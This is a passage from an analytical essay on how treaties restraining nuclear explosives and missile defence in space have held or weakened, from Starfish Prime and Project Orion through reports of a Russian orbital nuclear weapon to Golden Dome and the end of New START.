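In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear explosions in space. American engineers had by then spent five years designing a spaceship propelled by such explosions, which never flew. Governments have since wanted nuclear explosives or bomb-grade fuel in space for other purposes, such as destroying satellites, deflecting asteroids and powering spacecraft.

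### Starfish Prime and the test ban

Between 1958 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union exploded several nuclear weapons at very high altitude to study the effects. *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test* (Stassinopoulos, 2015) describes the American test Starfish Prime, held on 9 July 1962. The 1.4-megaton bomb, roughly ninety times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, exploded about 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. People in Hawaii, about 1,100 kilometres away, saw the sky turn red. The explosion's electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that drives currents through wires, also disturbed electricity supplies and radio there.

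The damage in orbit took longer to appear. The explosion released about 10²⁹ electrons into the Earth's magnetic field, which trapped them in an artificial radiation belt. American scientists had not expected the belt to be so intense or to last so long. Electrons in its inner part lasted for years, while those farther out disappeared within weeks or months. Satellites that passed through the belt absorbed radiation on each orbit until their solar cells failed. Stassinopoulos counts seven satellites lost within months. The first was Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the test, which received about 100 times the dose its designers had expected. Cotterell (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*, reports damage to at least a third of the 24 satellites that were then in orbit or were launched in the following weeks.

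The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty thirteen months after Starfish Prime. Damage to satellites was probably a minor reason for it. The preamble mentions radioactive contamination of the environment, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both sides into negotiating. But the treaty covers outer space, where fallout was a smaller problem, and its parties gave up a kind of test they had conducted for several years.

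The National Archives copy of the treaty forbids any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion", a phrase that also rules out peaceful explosions. American negotiators had wanted an exception for these but dropped it in Moscow in July 1963 when the Soviet side objected.

### Project Orion

Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett, of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described a bomb-propelled vehicle in 1955. Theodore Taylor, a former bomb designer, started work on a practical version at the company General Atomic in 1958, soon after the first Soviet satellites. The physicist Freeman Dyson joined him, and later explained the machine and the politics that ended the project in *Death of a Project* (Dyson, 1965).

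An Orion ship would repeatedly throw a bomb out behind it and let the debris from each explosion push it forward. Shock absorbers would soften each jolt for the crew, and a shield would protect them from heat and radiation.

Nuclear propulsion was attractive for its speed. A rocket accelerates by expelling gas backwards, and the faster the gas leaves, the less the rocket has to weigh at the start. If V is the speed of the exhaust and Δv is the total change of speed a journey requires, the starting weight divided by the final weight is e^(Δv/V), where e is about 2.7. For a given final weight, the starting weight therefore almost triples each time Δv increases by V. Dyson put the upper limit for V at about 4 kilometres per second for chemical rockets and 8 for rockets that heat gas in a nuclear reactor. At those limits, a journey with a Δv of 16 kilometres per second would require a chemical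 rocket to weigh about 55 tonnes at the start for every tonne left at the end, and a nuclear-heated one about 7.

The heat that an engine can survive sets these limits. An Orion ship would avoid them because the bomb would explode outside it and the hot debris would touch it too briefly to do more than superficial damage. A reactor-powered electric engine can also expel its exhaust very fast, but its thrust is so weak that the ship gains speed slowly. Taylor's group designed Orion ships that could take eight people and 100 tons of payload to Mars and back. Saturn rockets, which NASA was developing for its Moon programme, would have lifted them into space.

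Nobody built one. The project cost $10 million over seven years and consisted of theory, design studies, physics experiments and tests of components.

### How much of this was the treaty's doing?

Dyson blamed Orion's end on the Defense Department, the heads of NASA, the promoters of the test ban and scientists in general. The Air Force had paid for the work since 1960 and by law could fund only military projects, so each year its officials had to invent military reasons for a ship meant to explore the planets. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and his research chief, Harold Brown, found those reasons spurious or dangerous and refused to let the project grow. Most scientists thought propulsion was a job for engineers and preferred to spend the money on instruments.

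NASA gave Orion a small study contract in 1963, the year of the treaty. In 1964 the Air Force said it would continue only if NASA made a serious contribution, and NASA declined that December. By Dyson's account, NASA's leaders mainly wanted political stability, and any official who thought about Orion pictured a shipload of bombs going off at once and destroying half of Florida. This fear would have remained even if engineers had made such an accident impossible, which they could do.

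Most of the treaty's promoters, who included much of Congress and the White House staff, had never heard of Orion. The president's science advisers knew of it, but as an Air Force plan for military operations in space, and they were already trying to keep the arms race out of orbit.

The treaty was therefore only one of several causes of Orion's end. The project survived for about seventeen months after governments signed the treaty, and the Defense Department had been refusing it larger budgets before then. Orion might well have ended without a treaty. But the ban made it illegal to fly, so even a president who liked the idea would have had to amend the treaty or leave it. The same is still true for anyone in a member state who wants to revive Orion.

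Dyson himself chose the treaty over Orion. In an interview recorded in 1998, Web of Stories' *The nuclear test ban and the end of Project Orion*, he recalled spending the summers of 1962 and 1963 at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where he plotted the number of nuclear tests per year since 1945 and found that it doubled about every three years. He reasoned that each test took about three years to prepare and left two new questions, which needed two more tests. He concluded that only a ban could stop this growth. He had also calculated how many people Orion's fallout might kill. The project's estimate was small compared with deaths from coal mining or traffic, but he came to believe that the public would not accept it. The documentary makers Retro Report quote him saying that he then testified in the Senate for a treaty that "meant death to Orion".

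Orion is a clear example of the need route failing. Engineers had a use for nuclear explosions that existed only in space and offered a large technical advantage, but they got no exception. Dyson thought this was the first time in modern history that politics had suppressed a major expansion of technology, and he acknowledged that many people would welcome the precedent. Orion is also an early example of what Deudney calls relinquishment.

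But the pressure was weaker than the engineers' enthusiasm suggests. NASA could reach the Moon with chemical rockets, and no government had decided to send people to Mars. A government that had decided to do so, and had found no other way to get them there, would have pushed harder.

### A Russian nuclear weapon against satellites

In February 2024 Mike Turner, chair of the House Intelligence Committee, pressed President Biden to declassify information about a serious threat to national security. The White House then confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, and unnamed officials described it as nuclear. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026) recounts these events and the more specific claims that followed in November 2026.

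Suspicion first fell on Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022 into an unusually high orbit with few other satellites. Russia said it was for scientific research. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that no American official had claimed it carried a nuclear weapon. SWP (2025), a German foreign policy institute, described a consensus that it was not a live weapon, although American news organisations had reported that it carried a dummy warhead. Radar operators noticed in late 2024 that the satellite was tumbling, and analysts quoted by The Jerusalem Post thought it had probably stopped working.

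American intelligence still considers the programme active. The Defense Intelligence Agency released a new edition of *Challenges to Security in Space* in October 2026 (David, 2026, *Space Warfare and New Worries*). In it, the agency finds that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*).

On 23 November the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch such a satellite before the end of the year. The outlets called it Sputnik-S and said that Russia had assembled it several years earlier and was keeping it near Moscow. The German government said it took the reports very seriously but would not confirm them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons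 in Space* (2026) notes that the reports agree with earlier reporting by the American columnist David Ignatius, though this agreement is weaker support if both relied on the same intelligence.

Russia's embassy in Berlin called the reports propaganda and said that Russia "strictly adheres" to the Outer Space Treaty, and the Kremlin also dismissed them, according to The Express Tribune's *NATO believes Russia is ready to launch nuclear-armed satellite, German media say* (2026).

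Some independent experts are sceptical too. *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (Cole, 2026) quotes Pavel Podvig, who has studied Russian nuclear forces for decades, as saying that the evidence was "extremely thin, and I am being generous". He added that even a government that wanted such an explosion would have better ways to cause one than keeping a weapon in orbit. William Alberque, a former head of NATO's non-proliferation centre, reads the German disclosures as an attempt to dissuade Russia by exposing its plans. If so, the absence of a launch would be consistent with both men's views.

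### What Article IV would forbid

Russia would violate Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty by placing a nuclear weapon in orbit, even if the weapon never exploded. An explosion would also violate the test ban. Russia is a party to both treaties.

The article leaves several related activities legal. Cosmos 2553 would not have violated it by carrying a dummy warhead, since a dummy is not a nuclear weapon. Ground-based nuclear missiles aimed at satellites would also be lawful. The United States had such missiles on Johnston Island from 1964 to 1975, and the Outer Space Treaty, which it joined in 1967, did not require it to remove them. Such missiles would be one alternative to an orbiting weapon, though using them would break the test ban.

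On 24 April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the ban in Article IV. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it and China abstained. Russian diplomats argued that the resolution should have covered all types of weapons in space. The veto did not change Russia's obligations, because the treaty is binding with or without a Council resolution. But it suggests that the Council would be unable to respond to a violation, since Russia could also veto a resolution responding to one.

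### What an explosion would do now

Cotterell cites an estimate of about 15,800 working satellites in orbit, compared with the two dozen exposed to Starfish Prime. Cole describes a November 2026 study by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Princeton that modelled a one-megaton explosion 300 miles above the South Atlantic. Repeated passes through the new radiation belt disabled about 98 per cent of the modelled satellites within a week. Satellites that could no longer steer then collided about 20 times in two years. The thin upper air would drag down many of the lower satellites, but replacements might face radiation and debris for years.

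Alberque points out that Russian and Chinese satellites would fail along with American ones. This gives Russia a reason for restraint that does not depend on the treaty. But Russia has less to lose than the United States, which, together with its companies, owns most of the satellites in low orbit. A Russian government that expected to lose a war might therefore sacrifice its own satellites to destroy American ones.

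Some of the satellites at risk give early warning of missile attacks or carry orders to nuclear forces. A government that lost them might interpret the loss as the start of a nuclear first strike.

### Is this restraint reversal?

If the allegations are true, this case fits the threat route well. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) argues that the Soviet Union and later Russia invested in anti-satellite weapons to keep their nuclear deterrent credible. Their planners saw destroying American satellites as part of a wider nuclear war. On this account, Russia fears what the United States can do through space, and American plans for interceptors in orbit can only add to that fear. No settlers are involved, which supports the view that limits can weaken long before anyone lives beyond Earth.

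The last condition of the test also looks easier to meet than usual. Without thousands of satellites, an orbiting bomb would have few targets, and Russia would have little reason to build one. Rivalry on Earth is the motive for attacking, but rivalry alone would not lead a government to violate Article IV.

Only the third condition, that the restraint has weakened, is in doubt. No country is known to have placed a nuclear weapon in orbit in the nearly sixty years since the treaty. A government can design and even assemble such a weapon without breaking Article IV, and Russia still publicly claims to comply with the article. A confirmed launch would make this one of the strongest cases for Deudney's argument, but until then it is evidence of pressure on a rule that still holds.

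### Checking a satellite for a bomb

There is no agreed way to find out whether Sputnik-S carries a warhead. The Outer Space Treaty grants a right to visit bases on other worlds but not satellites in orbit, and it has no procedure for inspecting satellites before launch.

Three policy institutes, among them the Secure World Foundation, published a joint report on the problem in November 2026. According to Cotterell, they concluded that verification is "feasible", though difficult and likely to come in small steps. Governments could jointly test methods of detecting a weapon in orbit, agree in advance on how to handle disputed evidence, and invite one another to inspect satellites before launch. The United States, Russia and China recently agreed to hold talks on nuclear risk, where they could discuss these ideas.

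Inspection before launch is technically the most attractive option, because inspectors could take their instruments right up to the satellite. It is also politically the hardest, because it would expose a spy satellite's cameras or antennas to a rival, and Russia would have to agree to inspections that might prove the allegations.

Militarnyi's *Russia Ends 60-Year Practice of Reporting Military Satellites to UN* (2026) reports that Russia has stopped giving the United Nations information about satellites its defence ministry operates. The first satellite it left out was Cosmos 2600, launched on 5 February 2026. The change follows a Russian law of July 2025, under which the ministry no longer has to report its satellites to the national space authorities.

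The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who catalogues launches, says this violates the Registration Convention, a treaty in force since 1976. It requires parties to supply each registered object's launch date, basic orbit and general function. Gohd (2026) also calls it a violation in *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*.

The practical loss is modest because foreign radars can track a large satellite without Russia's help, and Soviet and Russian notices usually said only that a military satellite served the defence ministry. But the convention is one of the few space treaties that steadily produced information, and Russia has apparently abandoned part of it without withdrawing. This is a better documented example of a weakening restraint than Sputnik-S, although the convention limits secrecy rather than weapons. The new law covers all the ministry's satellites,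 so it is poor evidence that Russia is hiding a particular one.

### Nuclear explosives against asteroids

The argument for an exception would be much stronger if an asteroid were heading for Earth. Space agencies already have one way to deflect asteroids without explosives. In September 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, to change the moon's orbit, and it succeeded. According to *Internet of Spacecraft for Multi-planetary Defense and Prosperity* (Huo, 2022), DART had a mass of about 500 kilograms and carried no scientific payload beyond its navigation system and sensors. But if an asteroid were too large or too close for a collision to be enough, a nuclear explosion might be the only way to push it aside in time.

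The test ban would be the clearest legal obstacle. It would apply even on an asteroid, where no state has jurisdiction or control, because it prohibits taking part in a nuclear explosion "anywhere" in space (Centre for International Law, *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, 1963).

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty is less clear. It bans nuclear weapons, but a government could argue that a device built to move an asteroid is not a weapon. That argument would be more believable for a device launched straight at a particular asteroid than for one kept in orbit for years in case it was needed. A device in orbit could be aimed at something else, and other governments would have to trust its owner not to do that.

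States could change the test ban legally. Any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can demand a conference to consider it. A majority of all parties must approve the amendment, including the United States, Russia and Britain, so each of these three has a veto. A party can also withdraw on three months' notice. China and France never joined the test ban, so either could use a nuclear device against an asteroid without breaking it. With decades of warning, the law would therefore be an inconvenience. With only a few months' warning, the government that had the device would probably use it and defend its decision afterwards, and few others would object if it worked.

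Preparing for an emergency explosion is a greater danger to the ban than a single explosion, which need not do much harm. Engineers would want to test the device in space beforehand, and governments might want several ready for launch. Both would bring back activities that the parties gave up in the 1960s, for a threat that might not appear for centuries. This is the need route, and the need would be easier to defend than Orion's was.

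### Can asteroids be weapons?

Carl Sagan warned that a government able to push a dangerous asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push a harmless one towards it. The danger Deudney calls "natural threat amplification" rests on the same idea, and it could contribute to restraint reversal through the threat route.

Globus replies in The Space Review that missing Earth is much easier than hitting it. To turn a hit into a miss, engineers need only make the asteroid arrive a few minutes early or late. Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second and has a radius of about 6,400 kilometres, so it travels its own radius in about three and a half minutes. A defender who pushes the asteroid twice as hard as intended still succeeds, but an attacker has to keep the total timing error within a few minutes over years of flight, while the asteroid's composition and even the pressure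 of sunlight affect its path.

He adds that large asteroids rarely pass close enough to be useful as weapons. An attacker might wait hundreds of years for a suitable one and would then have to divert it years or decades before impact. Astronomers who track asteroids would probably notice the change in course in time to reverse it. A spy inside a tracking organisation might conceal the change, so Globus recommends having several independent organisations. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and they can strike a chosen target.

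This is a convincing argument against asteroids as weapons for the foreseeable future, though Globus concedes that a large mining industry that routinely moved asteroids would eventually make aiming practical. He also claims that it undermines Deudney's case for weakening treaties, since that case needs a threat to Earth. His argument does not fully support this claim. If nuclear explosives make better weapons than asteroids do, the main concern in a nuclear deflection programme is the explosive. A warhead on a rocket that can reach deep space is still dangerous even if asteroids are hard to aim.

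According to Issues in Science and Technology's *An Inflection Point for Space*, Deudney proposes that the main space powers jointly watch for asteroids and develop the means to divert them. Each would promise, with verification, not to build or deploy such systems alone. That would address Sagan's worry, because no single government could decide where to push an asteroid. The plan would be less effective at restraining nuclear explosives, since the nuclear powers already have warheads and powerful rockets and could combine them outside the joint programme. It might still prevent disputes over whether one country's planetary defence was really a weapon in orbit.

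### Weapon-grade fuel for reactors

Some reactors use the same material as nuclear bombs, although they do not explode like them. Uranium can be used in a weapon once engineers have greatly raised its share of uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. Since 1978, non-proliferation policy has moved civilian reactors away from weapon-grade uranium because a thief or a government could turn stored fuel into a bomb.

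Highly enriched uranium can make a space reactor lighter. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of uranium-235, and highly enriched fuel contains much less other uranium alongside it. The core and the shield that protects people or instruments from it can therefore be smaller. A somewhat heavier core hardly matters for most civilian reactors on Earth, but every kilogram sent to the Moon or deep space needs many kilograms of rocket and propellant.

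This is also the need route, though the limit is much weaker than the test ban. Neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the Outer Space Treaty forbids weapon-grade fuel in a peaceful reactor, so a government can make an exception by changing its own policy. The United States has tried to keep the exception narrow through a 2020 presidential directive on space policy that limited the use of such fuel. A few reactors in deep space would add little to the risk of theft once they had left Earth. The risk would come from making, storing and transporting the fuel before launch, and from the precedent, because a government that launched weapon-grade uranium would find it harder to persuade others to give it up.

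Such reactors could also make compliance with Article IV harder to verify. If inspectors found weapon-grade uranium aboard a satellite before launch, they could not tell from that alone whether they had found a reactor or a bomb. They would need to examine the design, which its owner might want to keep secret. Cotterell has been studying how nuclear safeguards could be used to verify the material aboard a spacecraft before launch. His approach would be simpler to apply if reactors in space used fuel that could not be used in a warhead.

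## Missile defence in space and the loss of nuclear arms treaties

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain almost defenceless against each other's nuclear missiles. Their Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned nationwide defences and interceptors in orbit. American plans for weapons in space strained the treaty in the 1980s, but it ended in 2002 because the United States planned to build interceptors on the ground.

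### Why a shield adds warheads

A government that deters attack by threatening to retaliate needs enough warheads to get past its enemy's defences. If it launches N warheads and the defences stop a share p of them, N(1 − p) arrive. For N to arrive, it must launch N/(1 − p). For a country with 1,000 warheads, this gives:

| Share stopped | Arriving out of 1,000 | Needed for 1,000 to arrive |
|---|---|---|
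| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 800 | 1,250 |
| 50% | 500 | 2,000 |
| 80% | 200 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 100 | 10,000 |

The defender can respond by adding interceptors, but both countries then pay for an arms race that leaves them about as vulnerable as before. A real shield is limited by its number of interceptors rather than by a fixed success rate, which usually makes the attacker's response cheaper. Even if every shot hits, 100 interceptors stop only 100 warheads, so the attacker can offset them by adding 100 warheads. In the 1970s, 34 American Minuteman III missiles could carry that many.

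Defences are more alarming when combined with a first strike. If a surprise attack destroyed 900 of the 1,000 warheads before launch, the same 100 interceptors might stop every warhead fired in retaliation. A government that feared this would be tempted to launch its missiles early in a crisis, before they were destroyed.

Both governments accepted this reasoning. In the treaty's preamble, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, they called limits on missile defences "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". The treaty allowed each country two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol, included in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union chose to defend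 Moscow. The United States briefly defended missile silos in North Dakota and dismantled that system in 1976, according to *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, a summary by the legislators' network PNND.

Under Article V, each party promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" missile defence systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Neither had interceptors in orbit, so the ban on space-based systems was another limit that governments accepted before they could use the territory. The treaty had no expiry date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

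Access to orbit also made it possible to verify the treaty. Article XII relied on each side's "national technical means", chiefly photographic satellites, and forbade interference with them. Soviet leaders had refused for decades to let American inspectors into their military sites, so without satellites there would probably have been no treaty.

### What orbit offered the Strategic Defense Initiative

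In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) trace the idea of interceptors in orbit to BAMBI, a 1961 US Air Force programme. President Reagan revived the idea in March 1983 when he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that critics called Star Wars.

Space-based missile defence was attractive because it might hit missiles as they rose. A long-range missile burns its engines for about three to five minutes. During this boost phase it is a large, bright target and has not yet released its warheads. The biggest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried up to ten warheads, so one early hit could replace ten later ones. After the warheads separate, they coast through space among decoys that are hard to tell from them, because in a vacuum a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Soviet silos were too deep inside the country for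 an interceptor on land or at sea to reach a rising missile in time, but an interceptor in orbit might already be overhead.

Physicists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, with Edward Teller's backing, worked on an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb. The bomb would explode in space, and thin rods around it would turn some of its energy into narrow beams of X-rays just before the explosion destroyed the rods. Each beam could hit a different missile.

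This design conflicted with three treaties. Keeping the bomb in orbit would have violated Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, testing it in space would have violated the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and the ABM Treaty restricted any defence based in space. Supporters suggested launching the lasers from submarines on warning of an attack, which would have avoided only the conflict with the Outer Space Treaty. Livermore legally tested the idea underground in Nevada several times, but other scientists disputed the results, and the project ended in the early 1990s. Like Project Orion, the project is an example of the need route, though in this case the weapon failed technically before any president had to decide whether to seek an exception.

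By the late 1980s, SDI's managers preferred a simpler design called Brilliant Pebbles, in which thousands of small satellites would each use their own sensors to find a missile and ram it. The programme never deployed such a system.

### The "broad" reading of 1985

On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test defences that used new physical concepts. Under this reading, according to Kennedy's *Treaty Interpretation by the Executive Branch*, the United States could have developed and tested lasers and particle beams in space, but not deployed them.

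The legal dispute was about two passages. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In Agreed Statement D, which is attached to the treaty, the parties agreed to discuss limits on future systems "based on other physical principles". The administration's lawyers argued that Article V must therefore apply only to the kinds of equipment known in 1972, because if it had already banned lasers in orbit, there would have been nothing left to discuss.

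Defenders of the older, "narrow" reading replied that the word "currently" made the list of equipment illustrative, so Article V covered any device in space that did the same job. They held that Statement D dealt with new devices at fixed sites on land, which Article V does not mention. This reading is more convincing because it leaves neither passage redundant. The broad reading would have let either country test a complete laser defence in orbit, even though the treaty was meant to prevent preparations for a national missile defence.

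Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, complained that the new interpretation would gut the treaty, and many NATO allies opposed it. Later that October, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States would keep to the narrow reading in practice, as the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* recounts. Paul Nitze, the president's adviser on arms control, wrote in a memo that month that continued support from Congress and the allies was essential.

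Supporters of SDI continued to campaign for it. *Weighing the Evidence*, a 1987 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argued that the narrow reading was preventing scientists from building on their early breakthroughs.

The strongest resistance came from the Senate, where Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, warned Reagan that an abrupt change in the treaty's interpretation would provoke "a constitutional confrontation of profound dimensions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. Senators had approved the treaty on one understanding, and their approval would have been nearly meaningless if a president could later substitute another. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the broad reading but acknowledged that some Nixon officials had implied the opposite before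 the 1972 vote. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reports that both governments had followed the narrow reading for 15 years.

On 17 September 1987 the Senate voted 58 to 38 to set aside an amendment that would have removed restrictions on testing space-based defences, as Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 248* records. Congress also gave SDI much less money than Reagan requested. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

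SDI did more damage to negotiations than to the treaty. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles, and even all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory for ten years, Reagan refused, and the talks collapsed. Here the threat route worked against a proposed restraint, not an existing one. But the effect was temporary. Gorbachev dropped the demand, and in 1987 the two governments agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. In 1991 they signed START, which cut long-range weapons.

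### The withdrawal of 2002

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left six months later. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, work started within days on a missile defence site at Delta Junction, Alaska, which the treaty had banned.

Bush argued that the Cold War was over and that the treaty kept his government from protecting Americans against terrorists and "rogue states". North Korea had fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in 1998. His administration planned a few dozen ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, which would hit warheads in space. It also wanted a small experiment with interceptors in orbit, but Congress declined to fund it.

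This history counts against a simple version of Deudney's argument. Even if nobody had proposed weapons in orbit, the Bush administration would have needed to amend or leave the treaty to build its national defence. Article V's ban on space-based interceptors disappeared because it was in the same treaty. Deudney expects the opening of a frontier to undo restraints, but in this case the loss of the treaty came first and opened space to a weapon.

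Russia responded mildly at first. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after it took effect, his government renounced START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never come into force. Yet three weeks earlier, he and Bush had signed a treaty limiting each country to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550.

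The number of deployed American and Russian warheads declined for more than a decade after the ABM Treaty ended, although a missile shield gives an adversary reason to deploy more. The American shield was probably too small to have that effect. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11, which would hardly change the result of a Russian attack.

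Russia developed new ways of delivering warheads, and in a March 2018 speech Putin presented several of them as a reply to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Avangard is a glider that is launched on a missile and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that flies low, and Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone. All three avoid the predictable arc through space where American interceptors are designed to hit warheads. New START's limits covered missiles armed with Avangard but not Burevestnik or Poseidon.

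According to a summary in Law & Liberty, Deudney thinks missile defence encourages countermeasures and potentially destabilising weapons such as hypersonic missiles. The history of Avangard partly supports this view, because Soviet engineers started work on its forerunner in the 1980s in response to SDI. But Putin's explanation was also politically convenient, as he gave the speech less than three weeks before a presidential election. And 44 interceptors are a weak reason for building several new kinds of nuclear weapon. Russian planners were more likely preparing for a larger American defence system later.

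### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a defence against missiles from any adversary, including large numbers of interceptors in orbit. The programme, now called Golden Dome, violates no treaty in force. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, so it does not cover these interceptors, which would destroy missiles by colliding with them.

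The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, estimated in May 2026 that a system matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. More than half would go to the orbital interceptors. The CBO assumed that engaging ten missiles launched at nearly the same time would take 7,800 satellites, or 780 per missile, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*.

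The number is so high because satellites in low orbit constantly move relative to the ground. An interceptor must be 300 to 500 kilometres up to reach a missile within the boost phase, and at that height it circles the Earth in about 90 minutes. Two shots at each of ten missiles require 20 interceptors near the launch site at every moment, while the other 7,780 are elsewhere in their orbits. Drag from the thin air also brings each satellite down within about five years, so the Pentagon would need to launch roughly 30,000 satellites to keep 7,800 in orbit for 20 years.

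An enemy could overcome this defence more cheaply than the United States could expand it. If the enemy added one missile to a salvo from the same region, the United States would need another 780 satellites by CBO's ratio. At $22 million each, they would cost about $17 billion, not counting replacements. New American land-based missiles cost a few hundred million dollars apiece, including their silos. In 1985 Nitze proposed that the United States should deploy defences only if they could survive an attack and if expanding them cost less than the missiles needed to defeat them. Against Russia or China, the orbital interceptors would fail his cost test by a wide margin.

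Lair and colleagues reach similar results using a model that Teller helped develop in 1990. They calculate that constellations would range from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors. The number depends heavily on how long the target missile burns, because a faster-burning missile gives interceptors less time to reach it. They conclude that Russia and China could easily adopt highly effective countermeasures.

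General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at $185 billion and says outside estimates misunderstand the design. The Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on that design, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had to assume the number and types of interceptors. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute puts the cost between $250 billion and $2.4 trillion. That range is wide mainly because nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many interceptors it wants in orbit.

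The first stage now looks more modest than the order called for. Guetlein said in September 2026 that the priority was a "coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", meaning a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. The first stage, due in 2028, will mostly connect existing defences. The second, due in 2035, is meant to use newer technology.

The orbital interceptors are still at the prototype stage. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and Jamison (2026), in *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, names Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon among the companies involved. In flight tests from 2027, the contractors must show that they can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. The Space Force will pay each team that succeeds $126 million, and the first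 another $40 million, out of a planned $3.2 billion in prizes. In July 2026 it also ordered 36 missile-tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion, as Dinner (2026) reports in *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*.

Congress may slow the programme, as it did in the 1980s. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators support Golden Dome but object to the Pentagon's reliance on one-off funding and have asked for an independent cost estimate. In August Guetlein warned that disagreement over funding could make the programme collapse.

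### The American case and the objections

The American case rests first on a government's duty to protect its citizens. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, made this argument when asked whether Golden Dome would be destabilising, and also cited China's investment in hypersonic weapons and threats from space. In February 2026 he added that adversaries had "already put interceptors in space". A spokesperson later said he meant anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground or aircraft, and a Chinese satellite with a grappling arm. These threaten satellites but do not defend against ballistic missiles.

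The argument for missile defence in space is fairly strong in the case of North Korea. A poor country cannot easily add hundreds of missiles, and its leaders might be harder to deter than Russia's or China's. But improved ground-based interceptors could address much of the same threat for less money.

Russia and China called the programme "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement in May 2025. They objected that it would extend combat into space and that it amounted to rejecting the link between offensive and defensive weapons, which was the basis of the ABM Treaty. Interceptors in orbit could probably also attack satellites, so both governments would have reason to fear them even if they didn't work against missiles. Their objections are partly self-serving, since both have developed anti-satellite weapons, and American intelligence believes Russia is working on a nuclear one. But CBO expects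 that they might enlarge their arsenals in response, even though their present forces could overwhelm the system it modelled.

### The end of New START

Besides capping warheads, New START allowed each country no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It came into force in 2011 and required inspections and regular data exchanges. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty expired. Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

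The United States wanted a different agreement mainly because of China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called for a "new era" of arms control that includes China. China has long resisted, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) explain in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

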